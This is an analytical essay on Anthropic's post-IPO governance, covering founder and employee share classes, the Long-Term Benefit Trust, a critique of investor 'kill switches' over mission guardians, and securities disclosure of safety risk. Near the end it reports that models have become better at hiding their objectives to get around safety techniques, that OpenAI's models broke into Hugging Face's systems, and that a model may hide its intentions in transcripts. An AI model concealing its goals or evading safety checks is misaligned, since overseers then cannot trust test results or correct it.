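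The old formula had to change with the listing because all five of Anthropic's share classes are now common stock, so there are no preferred stockholders. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust without the agreement of the trustees or the public shareholders. The founders would act through Class F and the employees through Class E, which Popular AI describes as voting on specified protections. The founders could not overrule the Trust alone, since they receive no Class E stock.

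The claim is best supported for the designated seat, where the employees make the final decision if the board's nominating committee contests the Trust's.

Abolishing the Trust would be harder because Delaware law requires a board to approve a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it. The founders elect only three directors, so they would need the support of one of the Trust's four to reach a majority. If Anthropic kept the old 75 percent requirement, they would need three of the Trust's four.

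Suppose the Trust's directors want to replace Dario Amodei after a dispute over a model release, and the founders respond by asking the board to end the Trust's powers. The trustees can replace three of their directors if they waver, but they cannot easily replace the designated director, because the nominating committee could object and the employees could keep that person in the seat. If the designated director sides with the founders, the amendment ending the Trust's powers has four votes out of seven and can go to the founders and employees for approval.

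This plan would fail if the charter still contains the rule that loops found, which requires the Trust's consent to convert Class T, and if that rule also protects the Trust's powers. The founders and employees would then have to use the trust agreement, which might be a shorter route because changing a trust agreement does not automatically require a board vote.

Mowshowitz's claim about who has the final say is therefore plausible, but it makes overriding the Trust sound easier than it probably is. The founders would need to persuade the employees and, for a charter amendment, at least one director the Trust had elected. Trustees who expected this might get the board to dismiss the chief executive first.

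### What the employees' vote adds

With Class E, the founders would have to persuade employees instead of investors to change the Trust by the first route. Under the old formula, the Series A investors could block that route. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on AI risk, led that round, so the blocking vote may have belonged partly to someone who cared about the mission.

Employees who hold shares are not obviously better or worse guardians of the mission, since those who believe in it also have jobs and shares to protect. If the Trust blocked a profitable product and the founders wanted to override it, a safety researcher who disagreed with them would be voting against her bosses and her own financial interest.

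The new arrangement protects the Trust very well from outside investors. Before the IPO, a coalition with 85 percent of the votes might have been able to change the Trust even if some founders objected. Today, a hedge fund that bought every publicly traded Class A share could not change the Trust without the founders. But the arrangement leaves the Trust more exposed to the founders themselves, because four of them can now cast the whole Class F vote. The older rule for separate groups would probably have required six to agree.

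### What a public shareholder's vote can still do

Public shareholders can decide the result when the founders are deadlocked. They can also block some charter amendments, because Delaware law gives a class of stock a separate vote on any amendment that would adversely change its powers, preferences or special rights. If the founders tried to cut each Class A share to half a vote, the Class A holders could vote down the change. But Delaware's Supreme Court has read this protection narrowly. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, it held that nonvoting stockholders had no separate vote on amendments that shielded officers from some lawsuits, because the right to sue was not a special right of their class.

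Shareholders can also propose resolutions. Under the SEC's rule as it stood at the start of 2026, a shareholder could require a company to put a proposal to a vote after owning $25,000 of its stock for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Someone who bought about 300 Anthropic shares in the offering would qualify in November 2027. The company can exclude proposals on some subjects, including ordinary business matters, and most proposals that pass are only requests.

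This right has also become less secure. In October 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested that Delaware companies might be able to exclude nonbinding proposals altogether. The following month, SEC staff announced that, for most proposals that season, they would stop reviewing companies' reasons for excluding them.

Suppose a shareholder asks Anthropic to report each year how often it delayed a model because of a safety test, and the founders oppose the idea. If 80 percent of outside shareholders' votes support the proposal, it receives about 34 percent of the total and fails. The company still has to publish the vote result, and anyone can work out from it that most investors other than the founders wanted the report. Directors who need investors' goodwill for the next share sale may publish the report anyway.

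Meta's experience suggests that such proposals are useful, but that a controlling founder can ignore them for a long time. Shareholder activists tried for years to use Meta's annual meetings to raise concerns about children's safety, and the company pushed back. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, according to a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan. Shareholders had warned the company early, though nobody can know whether acting on their proposals would have prevented the harm.

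Nasdaq's rules also give public shareholders less protection because Anthropic is a controlled company. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of directors to be independent, and independent directors to oversee executive pay and choose board nominees. Controlled companies can opt out of these rules, so the founders could sit on the committee that decides what the company pays them. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, and Daniela Amodei received $16.4 million. Controlled companies still need an independent audit committee to oversee the accounts.

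For now, this exemption is less of a disadvantage to investors because the Trust can elect independent outsiders to four of the seven board seats. Anthropic's status also appears to depend on the Trust's power to elect a board majority. If so, the company could remain exempt after the founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed. Class A holders could then elect three directors, but the Trust would still elect the other four.

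### Palantir, Meta and the New York Times

In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* named the closest model for the founders' share. Palantir, a data analysis company, went public in 2020 with its own Class F stock for its founders Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and Stephen Cohen. That stock's votes adjust so that the three can generally keep up to 49.999999 percent of the total, as long as together they hold a minimum number of shares. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) describes the common principle as separating economic interest from voting control.

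Palantir's percentage generally includes the votes from its founders' other shares, while Anthropic's founders get 50.1 percent in addition to the votes from their other shares. But Palantir has no equivalent of the Trust, so its founders vote on every board seat. Anthropic's founders have more control over three seats but no vote on the other four.

Meta uses a more common arrangement, in which Mark Zuckerberg's Class B shares carry ten votes each, giving him around 60 percent of the votes with roughly 13 percent of the stock. A founder with ten-vote shares loses control after selling or giving away enough stock. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites Zuckerberg as a precedent, along with Snap co-founder Evan Spiegel, who also has extra votes.

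Zuckerberg ran into this problem after he promised to give away 99 percent of his shares. In 2016 Facebook (now Meta) planned to issue nonvoting stock that would have let him donate most of his wealth and stay in control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, days before the trial. Anthropic's founders face the same problem because of their 80 percent pledge, and the Class F share solved it before the public owned any stock. Investors could read the terms before buying, so they have less reason to complain than Facebook's did.

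The New York Times Company's reason for limiting shareholders' power is closer to Anthropic's. A trust of the Ochs-Sulzberger family holds most of the company's Class B stock, which elects about 70 percent of the directors, and the family says its control protects the newspaper's independence. Public shareholders elect the rest, and the family's Class B votes do not count in that election. In 2008 the investment firms Harbinger and Firebrand campaigned for those seats and got two of their candidates onto the board, but the family kept its majority.

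At Anthropic, the equivalent seats are the three that the Trust does not control, and the founders vote on all of them. Anthropic could have followed the newspaper by letting public shareholders alone elect one or two directors. They could have questioned management in private and seen confidential information, while the Trust kept its majority. An investor who dislikes Anthropic's spending can ask to meet the directors but cannot elect one.

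### Arguments for and against founder control

In the S-1, Anthropic describes the seven founders, who have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020, as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company also warns that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with investors' short-, medium- or long-term financial interests. As an example, it cites its decision not to develop image and video generators, which would have used computing power it wanted for research and safety. An activist fund could easily calculate the revenue lost to such a choice, but would find it much harder to put a value on the research.

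The law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani made a general version of this argument in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). Founders may see value in a plan that investors cannot yet assess, and control lets them pursue it without persuading investors at every step. One example is a plan to develop AI carefully in the belief that this will pay off in the long run. Investors might be right to doubt it, but they could force the company to abandon it before anyone knew whether it would work.

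This argument is weaker at Anthropic than at most founder-controlled companies, because the Trust already prevented investors from taking over the board. Without the founders' Class F share, investors could have won at most three of the seven seats, and could not have forced through a merger or charter amendment that the board's majority opposed. The share adds protection against a minority of hostile directors and, more importantly, against investors who gather enough votes to change the Trust.

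Stock returns offer some support for founder control. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. In their first three years of trading, those with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can insist on extra votes when investors are especially eager to buy, so the companies that grant them may have been more promising to begin with. Three years is also a short time to judge an arrangement that could last for decades.

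The Council of Institutional Investors, an association whose members include large American pension funds, wants every share to have one vote. If a company lists with unequal votes, the Council asks it to end them within seven years. Under a rule like this, Anthropic's founders could keep their extra votes until November 2033 and would then have to persuade other shareholders to extend them. Activists would also know exactly when to prepare a campaign, perhaps just as the decisions about AI become most dangerous.

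Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, two scholars of corporate governance, argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that the case for founder control weakens over time. A founder who is the best leader at the IPO may not be the best one 20 years later. Founders also tend to sell shares as the years pass, so they bear less of the loss from their own bad decisions. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their shares, which would shrink their stake faster.

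A founder's smaller financial stake can benefit a mission-driven company. A founder with $4 billion left in Anthropic may find it easier to delay a lucrative model than one with $20 billion, though both have plenty to lose. But the danger Bebchuk and Kastiel describe remains, because founders with little money at stake can also be careless or use the company for their own purposes at other people's expense.

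Wise objects more simply that public shareholders must take the founders' stewardship on faith. Tesla is a familiar example of the risk of relying on one person. Reuters describes its shares as notoriously volatile in response to Elon Musk's posts. Anthropic depends less on any individual because it requires four votes out of seven, but the seven are close colleagues, two of them siblings, and may share blind spots. Fortune reported a warning from Harvard law professor Jesse Fried that people who guard a mission can end up achieving the opposite of what they intended.

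The Trust's directors can check the founders by dismissing Dario Amodei as chief executive, and the founders' 50.1 percent gives them no vote on that decision. But dismissal would be a drastic response to a routine disagreement, and the founders might then ask the employees to help them overrule the Trust. Suppose four founders decide that a competitor's progress justifies releasing a model before its tests are finished. Public shareholders who object cannot elect a director to oppose the release, so stopping it would depend on the Trust's directors and on whether the employees supported them.

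## Whether investors should be able to remove the people who guard a mission

Before Anthropic's IPO, a large enough majority of its stockholders could change the Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. People worried about AI safety saw this as a weakness. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, see it as a sensible precaution and call it a "kill switch". Their paper appeared in May, more than five months before Anthropic published its S-1, and remains the fullest argument that investors should be able to remove people like the trustees.

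### The argument

A mission guardian is a person or body outside the investors with power to put a company's mission ahead of their returns. Fried and Reiter write about guardians who also choose their own successors. They found only three companies that combine such guardians with profit-seeking investors and a mission that can clash sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

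1. Investors cannot replace the guardians, and no bonus scheme can reward them for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that benefit as an accountant measures profit. Guardians may therefore impose large losses on investors.
2. The owners, investors and employees who stand to lose will fight back with whatever powers they have.
3. The guardians may lose the fight and leave their own mission worse off than if they had done nothing.
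4. A large majority of investors should therefore be able to remove them.

The paper calls harm to both the investors and the mission "double trouble", and the danger of such harm "Ben & Jerry's risk". It never states the step about fighting back as a separate premise, but both of its examples depend on that step.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever, 2000 to 2025

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes. By 1999 its stock had lost nearly half its peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board at its new subsidiary. Independent directors held nine of the 11 seats. They elected one another, and no one else could remove them. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever appointed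 the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

This arrangement worked without open conflict for two decades. The board says that in 2008 its objections stopped Unilever from closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont.

Ben & Jerry's and Unilever fell out over sales in Israel. Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream there under license since the late 1980s, including in territories beyond the country's 1967 borders. Activists began pressing the Ben & Jerry's board to end sales in those territories around 2014, and Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took up the issue. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbade Zinger to refuse customers in the territories while serving those in Israel, so ending sales in the territories meant ending them in Israel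 too. The chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, a Unilever appointee, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", but the board publicly disowned that promise.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Zinger sued, as did customers in Israel and shareholders in the United States. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who had advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott, joined the board in July 2022. Jope announced his retirement two months later.

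By then Unilever had settled with Zinger. In June 2022 it gave him the Israeli business outright, with the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. He no longer needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew a license, and could sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The independent directors sued Unilever in July 2022, settled that December, and sued again in November 2024.

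In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. New bylaws limited Ben & Jerry's independent directors to nine years, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

### OpenAI, 17 to 22 November 2023

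OpenAI's nonprofit board had much more power than Ben & Jerry's directors, because it controlled the whole business. OpenAI had warned investors in its for-profit subsidiary, in writing, to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

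At noon on Friday 17 November, the other directors, except Brockman, told Altman on a video call that he was fired. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned. Microsoft, which owned 49 percent of the for-profit business, learned of the decision only minutes before the announcement.

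Over the weekend Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's executives pressed the board to take Altman back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that the directors' duty could not include letting the company collapse. One director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On Sunday the board hired another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft responded by offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

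On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever signed it, though Sutskever had helped remove Altman. By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again and every director except D'Angelo was leaving. A week later, when the new board took over, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have an observer at board meetings. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to found competing companies.

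### How much the guardians cost investors

It is hard to tell what caused Unilever's losses. Its share price fell in July 2021, the same week it reported disappointing results and warned about rising commodity costs. Gioino gives a larger figure, a drop of between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months, but a longer period includes more unrelated news. In January 2022, for example, Unilever's £50 billion bid for GSK's consumer health business failed and its shares slumped. A Reuters headline cited in the paper connects Jope's departure to that bid and to Peltz's arrival, and does not mention ice cream.

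Gioino puts the states' divestments at almost $1 billion. That is less than 1 percent of Unilever's value at the time, and a pension fund that sells its shares passes them to another investor. The directors certainly cost Unilever legal fees, bad publicity and a great deal of management time. Whether they cost it billions is unproven. (Fried discloses in the paper that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses.)

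The financial danger at OpenAI was much clearer, though it passed within days. If 700 employees had left, the investors would have owned most of an AI company that had few people left to run it.

Fried and Reiter use "accountability" to mean that investors can replace the guardians. They are right that the guardians at both companies were unaccountable in that narrow sense, although the guardians did have legal duties.

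### Who reversed the decision at OpenAI

Investor pressure alone did not sway the board. Microsoft and Thrive had been lobbying since the first weekend, and the board hired Shear anyway. It gave way only after the employees' letter, so the threat of a mass departure was probably decisive.

But the investors made that threat believable. Microsoft's offer would let employees leave without losing their income or their colleagues. Many also had a financial stake in Altman's return, because Thrive was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would let them sell part of their holdings.

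OpenAI's investors could not vote to remove the directors, yet they got most of what they wanted within five days. A formal vote would probably have taken longer. The better argument for a removal right is that it might have made the directors more careful, perhaps by leading them to talk to Microsoft before they acted. Fried told Gioino that guardians whom investors can remove "don't want to be thrown out" and will back off if investors strongly object. That is plausible for most people, but less so for a director prepared to see the company destroyed.

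### Whether the mission came off worse

Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in the territories, but their campaign backfired and gave the seller, Zinger, permanent rights. If they had kept quiet, he would probably have renewed his license and continued selling, as he had for more than 30 years. The campaign's harm was that a later board could no longer stop him. That is a real setback, but a smaller one than "the opposite of their mission" suggests.

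The directors also won funding commitments from Unilever. In the 2022 settlement Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, and in 2023 it agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or their growers. Fried and Reiter list such payments among the costs to Unilever but do not count them as a gain for the mission. They should count as a modest gain, since the two sides soon disputed them and an arbitrator upheld Unilever's refusal to fund two of the groups that Mittal chose.

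van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, reads the same history quite differently. In her view, the independent directors' control of their own board was "surprisingly resilient" in protecting the social mission, and worked far better than Unilever's contractual promises. She was writing before Magnum's bylaws emptied the board, which makes the structure look less resilient than it did. Her advice to founders who care about a mission is to keep ownership and control, since a company that sells itself has little protection left.

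The Israeli episode can be used to argue for that advice as easily as for a kill switch. Unilever defeated the directors because it controlled the company's assets and chose its chief executive. If the directors had held a veto over the sale of the Israeli business, Zinger could not have obtained permanent rights without their consent. Stronger guardians would have been a greater burden on Unilever, but they would have been less likely to defeat their own purpose.

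At OpenAI, the claim that the guardians undermined their mission depends partly on why they acted. Fried and Reiter think safety was at least part of the reason. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, reports that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust instead. Fried and Reiter reply that the result was the same whatever the motive. That result was certainly bad for oversight, because the directors who had challenged the chief executive were gone and the chief executive was back. It is much less certain that OpenAI's models became more dangerous. Fried and Reiter say only that the company "may well have been rendered less safe", and they offer no measurement.

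### What three companies can show

The paper excludes other companies for sensible reasons. The Hershey Company and Novo Nordisk also answer to bodies with a mission, but those bodies fund a school and medical research out of the profits, so they want roughly what other shareholders want. Patagonia and Bosch have no outside investors. But these exclusions leave only two failures and one company too young to count as a success.

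Anthropic's Trust was about three years old when the paper appeared, and by a rough calculation, its quiet record is what one would expect with or without a kill switch. Ben & Jerry's guardians lasted about 21 years before their public crisis, and OpenAI's lasted about four and a half after it took on investors. That is two crises in roughly 26 years, or one every 13 years. If that rate were constant, a company would have about a four-in-five chance of getting through any given three years without a crisis. The paper suggests several explanations for the Trust's record, including luck with the people involved, but admits, "We don't know why."

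The two failures do show that guardians can badly misjudge their own power. That may be enough for an investor deciding whether to buy shares, but anyone designing a company also needs to consider how much a removal right would harm the mission.

### What a removable guardian can still protect

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust was meant to give directors the accountability and incentives that public benefit status alone does not provide. If investors can dismiss the trustees, the trustees become partly accountable to the people whose influence they are meant to balance.

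Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a new model that would add $50 billion to its value. The model also has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would wipe out the company and do $20 trillion of damage to everyone else. The shareholders' expected loss is about $15 billion, so on average they gain from releasing the model. The expected loss to everyone else is $200 billion. Shareholders would be acting rationally if they voted out trustees for blocking the release, even though those trustees would be doing their job.

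Fried and Reiter do not expect investors to use a kill switch when humanity is "actually at risk". They think most investors would not want to, and that fear of public criticism or government intervention would restrain the rest. This is convincing if everyone can see the danger, but less so if the evidence is a set of disputed test results, which is when a company most needs somebody willing to say no. However, some large funds might side with the trustees, because they own shares in nearly every listed company and would suffer from the wider damage.

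A high voting threshold leaves the guardians more independent than the phrase "kill switch" implies. Under the 85 percent requirement in Anthropic's old charter, for example, the trustees could defy most of the investors, but nearly all of the investors acting together could overrule them.

The argument's premises also don't fully support its conclusion. If the problem is that guardians are accountable to no one, they could be made accountable to someone other than investors. A court could remove them for misconduct, a public official could supervise them, or fixed terms could limit the damage any one person does. Each option has drawbacks, but the case for giving investors in particular the power to remove guardians rests on protecting investors, and the paper concedes that a kill switch "would substantially degrade guardians' ability to protect society".

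### Anthropic's structure before and after the IPO

Fried and Reiter judged Anthropic less likely than OpenAI to suffer a crisis, partly because its trustees have less reason to fight investors. The trustees' purpose includes stockholders' returns, and nothing requires them to ignore profit. They also have less power to fight, since they choose only some of the directors and have none of the OpenAI Foundation's vetoes over safety. As of May 2026, they could also lose their position through a stockholder vote, which Fried and Reiter call the most important difference between the two companies.

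The charter that the paper examined contained another limit. Certain matters, listed in an unpublished agreement, could require approval from 61 percent of the directors or from the director whom investors elected. The Trust's four directors were 57 percent of the seven-member board, so they needed at least one more vote on those matters. loops found that the charter no longer contained this clause by October. The IPO then changed more of what the paper had relied on.

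| | When the paper appeared | After the IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who can override the Trust | A supermajority of stockholders | Apparently the founders and employees together |
| Director elected by investors | One | None |
| Directors chosen by the Trust | Four of seven | Four of seven, with a possible challenge to one |
| Trustees' purpose | Mission, stockholders and others affected | Unchanged |

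In a footnote, Fried and Reiter predicted that an IPO would shrink the founders' percentage stakes, making it harder for them to stop other investors from using the kill switch. The stakes did shrink slightly, but the Class F share gave the founders 50.1 percent of the general vote. Under the terms of Anthropic's IPO, Wall Street can't veto the safety mission without the founders' support, contrary to the headline of Gioino's June article, "Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto".

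The paper calls guardians "partly insulated" if investors have a kill switch and "fully insulated" if they don't. It defines investors as people who buy shares mainly for the financial return, which excludes the founders and most employees. By that definition, Anthropic's trustees now appear to be fully insulated, like the guardians of the two companies that failed, though the trust agreement might give outside stockholders a separate way to remove the trustees. Anthropic's plans also move the company further from investors' control over time. KSL notes that the three-year board terms due to begin after the founders' era go against the trend at large American companies, which have mostly moved to electing every director annually.

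The case for preferring Anthropic therefore holds only in part. The Trust still has narrower powers than the OpenAI Foundation and a purpose that includes profit, but the founders and employees now hold the kill switch. They resemble the alliance that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. If they fell out with the trustees, they might be able to settle it by voting instead of threatening to resign, which would be less dangerous for the company. Investors would be safer from a sudden collapse but would have no protection from a costly decision that the founders and trustees agreed on.

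Fried's interview with Gioino took place almost five months before the S-1, so it does not cover these changes. Fried already considered the structure untested, and said that "10 or 15 years" of success might persuade another company to copy it. He also thought that needing the Trust's support could "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

### The complaint that guardians are too weak

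Most scholars of these structures have the opposite worry, which Fried and Reiter present fairly, that pressure for profit will overpower the mission. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, wrote after OpenAI's crisis that the profit motive would be hard to restrain, even with creative governance, in a business that needs so much cash. Gad Weiss points out that investors who pay in installments can threaten to withhold the next one, and that a founder the company cannot do without has similar power over it. An unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review* (2025) identifies employees paid in shares, whom it calls "superstakeholders", as another source of pressure and concludes that a drift towards profit may be "inevitable". Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir consider the influence of public-interest directors "largely symbolic".

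OpenAI's crisis fits this view at least as well as it fits Fried and Reiter's. The board had complete legal control of the company, but it could not keep the chief executive out for a week. Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed him, argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves. They wanted governments to regulate the industry, which would bind a company even if its directors lacked the courage to act.

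Outsiders have expressed similar doubts about the current guardians. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas described Anthropic's reliance on five trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

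Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, and that a kill switch makes this more likely. They reply that the same people can do too much at another time, and that removable guardians keep some influence. Fried told Gioino that such guardians can "push things in a certain direction, but they can't go too far". Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies help the public much, because competitors without guardians will take up whatever profitable projects those companies abandon. That is a reason to want rules for the whole industry, and it weakens the case for strong guardians as well as for removable ones. Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians as they are.

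The two complaints are compatible, because guardians whose only strong power is drastic may tolerate a lot and then overreach. Ben & Jerry's directors could not run the business, so when they wanted a change in Israel they resorted to a public announcement and then to lawsuits. OpenAI's directors distrusted their chief executive and fired him without preparing employees or investors. Guardians who can delay a single product have a milder option to use first. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has this power, but Anthropic's trustees do not.

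## What securities law makes the companies disclose about safety

Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders and apparently cannot remove its trustees either, but they can sue if the company misled them about what they were buying. They need only one share to do so, not the $2 million of stock required to sue over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty. US securities law lets a company take almost any risk as long as it describes the risk honestly to investors. The law therefore affects safety indirectly, through what Anthropic and OpenAI must say about safety and what a false statement could cost them.

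### Errors in the prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose the facts that SEC rules list, plus any others that investors need to avoid being misled. The rules require a section of risk factors explaining what makes the investment risky, but they don't specifically require companies to discuss AI safety. SEC staff read the drafts and send questions, but they don't guarantee that the answers are accurate. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 states that claiming otherwise is a crime.

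Enforcement falls largely to the buyers, who can recover losses under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration document contained a material error or omission when it took effect (18 November for Anthropic). They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

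Under Delaware law, Anthropic's directors are unlikely to have to pay damages for balancing profit and mission poorly. But they could have to pay for a false claim about safety testing in the prospectus, although insurance usually covers this. The directors whom the Trust elected faced the same risk, so they had a personal reason to check how the company described its safety work.

Suppose the prospectus had concealed a serious failure, and the shares fell to $50 when the news came out. Someone who bought at the offering price of $83 could claim up to $33 a share. If buyers could claim that much on all 1.127 billion shares in the offering, the total would be about $37 billion. Anthropic could reduce the total by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

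This protection weakens over time. The Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that buyers suing under section 11 must trace their shares to the registered offering. Once earlier holders begin selling unregistered shares on Nasdaq, most new buyers will be unable to tell whether their shares came from that offering. The chip and cloud companies that bought $26 billion of Class N stock privately cannot sue under section 11 over those shares.

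### Reports after the listing

A listed company must file an annual report and shorter reports during the year. Anthropic's first annual report is due in early 2027. In it, Anthropic must update its risk factors and discuss known trends likely to affect the business, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the report.

The SEC requires companies to disclose certain events on a form called an 8-K, generally within four business days, rather than waiting for the next regular report. The list of events includes directors' departures, major contracts and, since December 2023, material cybersecurity incidents. It doesn't include a failed safety test or a decision to release a model over the objections of the company's own researchers.

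In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Even if OpenAI had been listed, the cybersecurity rule might not have applied, because it concerns harm to a company's own systems and data. In that case, OpenAI would have had to disclose the incident only if another rule covered it or if its silence made its earlier statements misleading.

### The ban on misleading investors

SEC Rule 10b-5 bans false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. It also covers private companies, so it already applies to what OpenAI tells investors in its current private round. Once a company's shares trade publicly, a claim can rest on almost any statement that investors might rely on, including an interview, a blog post or a report on a model's safety tests. The statement that a PBC sends its stockholders about its public benefit could also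 support a claim.

Plaintiffs have more to prove here than under section 11. They must show that the company made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money because the truth came out. The SEC can bring a case without showing that anybody lost money.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of SEC Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, but a half-truth can. A developer whose model fails one of six safety tests can often say nothing about the tests. If it announces that the model "performed well in safety testing" and leaves out the failure, it may have broken the law.

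### When a small chance of disaster is material

These rules apply only to material facts. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. An omitted fact is material if it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

Courts decide whether a possible event is material by weighing its probability against its size. The Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied being in merger talks. The approach came from a 1968 appeals court decision about Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company whose first drill hole at an Ontario site had struck remarkably rich ore. Nobody yet knew how large the deposit was, but the court held that the find was material because a mine there could transform the company. It also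 held that insiders who bought stock before the announcement had broken the law.

For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a model failure that destroys the business has an expected loss of $1.5 billion, or 0.1% of its value. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that risk is material. If a new test result raised the chance to one in fifty, the expected loss would be $30 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter, and it would be very hard to argue that investors wouldn't care. Courts don't do this arithmetic formally, and no fixed number separates material from immaterial.

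Nobody knows the probability of a catastrophic failure to within a factor of ten, but that does not excuse a company from disclosing the evidence it has. The drug company Matrixx received reports that some users of its cold remedy Zicam had lost their sense of smell, and argued that it had nothing to disclose because the cases were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in 2011. By the same reasoning, a few transcripts in which a model hides its intentions could be material long before researchers can estimate how often it does so.

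The test also fits Anthropic's mission badly because it measures importance to investors. Harm to other people counts only to the extent that it harms the company through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws, and a shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares. Under the test, a failure that bankrupts Anthropic is therefore about as important as one that bankrupts it and also kills a million people. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers the dangers to shareholders at great length but says little about the dangers to everyone else. He traces the prospectus back to the railway manias and wants AI companies to publish a second one for the public. The complaint is fair, but it is mainly about the law, since an ordinary prospectus is not meant to warn the public.

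### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). They fill about 94 of its S-1's roughly 300 pages. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) calls them perhaps the wildest that any company has published before going public.

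The filing warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside Anthropic share this concern. It says misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, could lead autonomous systems to "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also covers misuse by people, including cyberattacks and biological threats.

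Anthropic's models already write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to detect misalignment, or plant weaknesses in later models. The company reports that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". This should be among the most useful warnings in the document for an investor, because it weakens the other reassurances, since a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can hide its objectives.

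The filing also treats safety as a commercial risk. It warns that choices such as forgoing image and video generators may conflict with investors' interests, and that the damage from an AI catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover.

The risk of political retaliation has already materialized. After Anthropic refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump said in February that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Nolan reports that a district court found in August that the government's actions were retaliatory, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns that, whoever wins, the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases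 or demand extra contractual protection.

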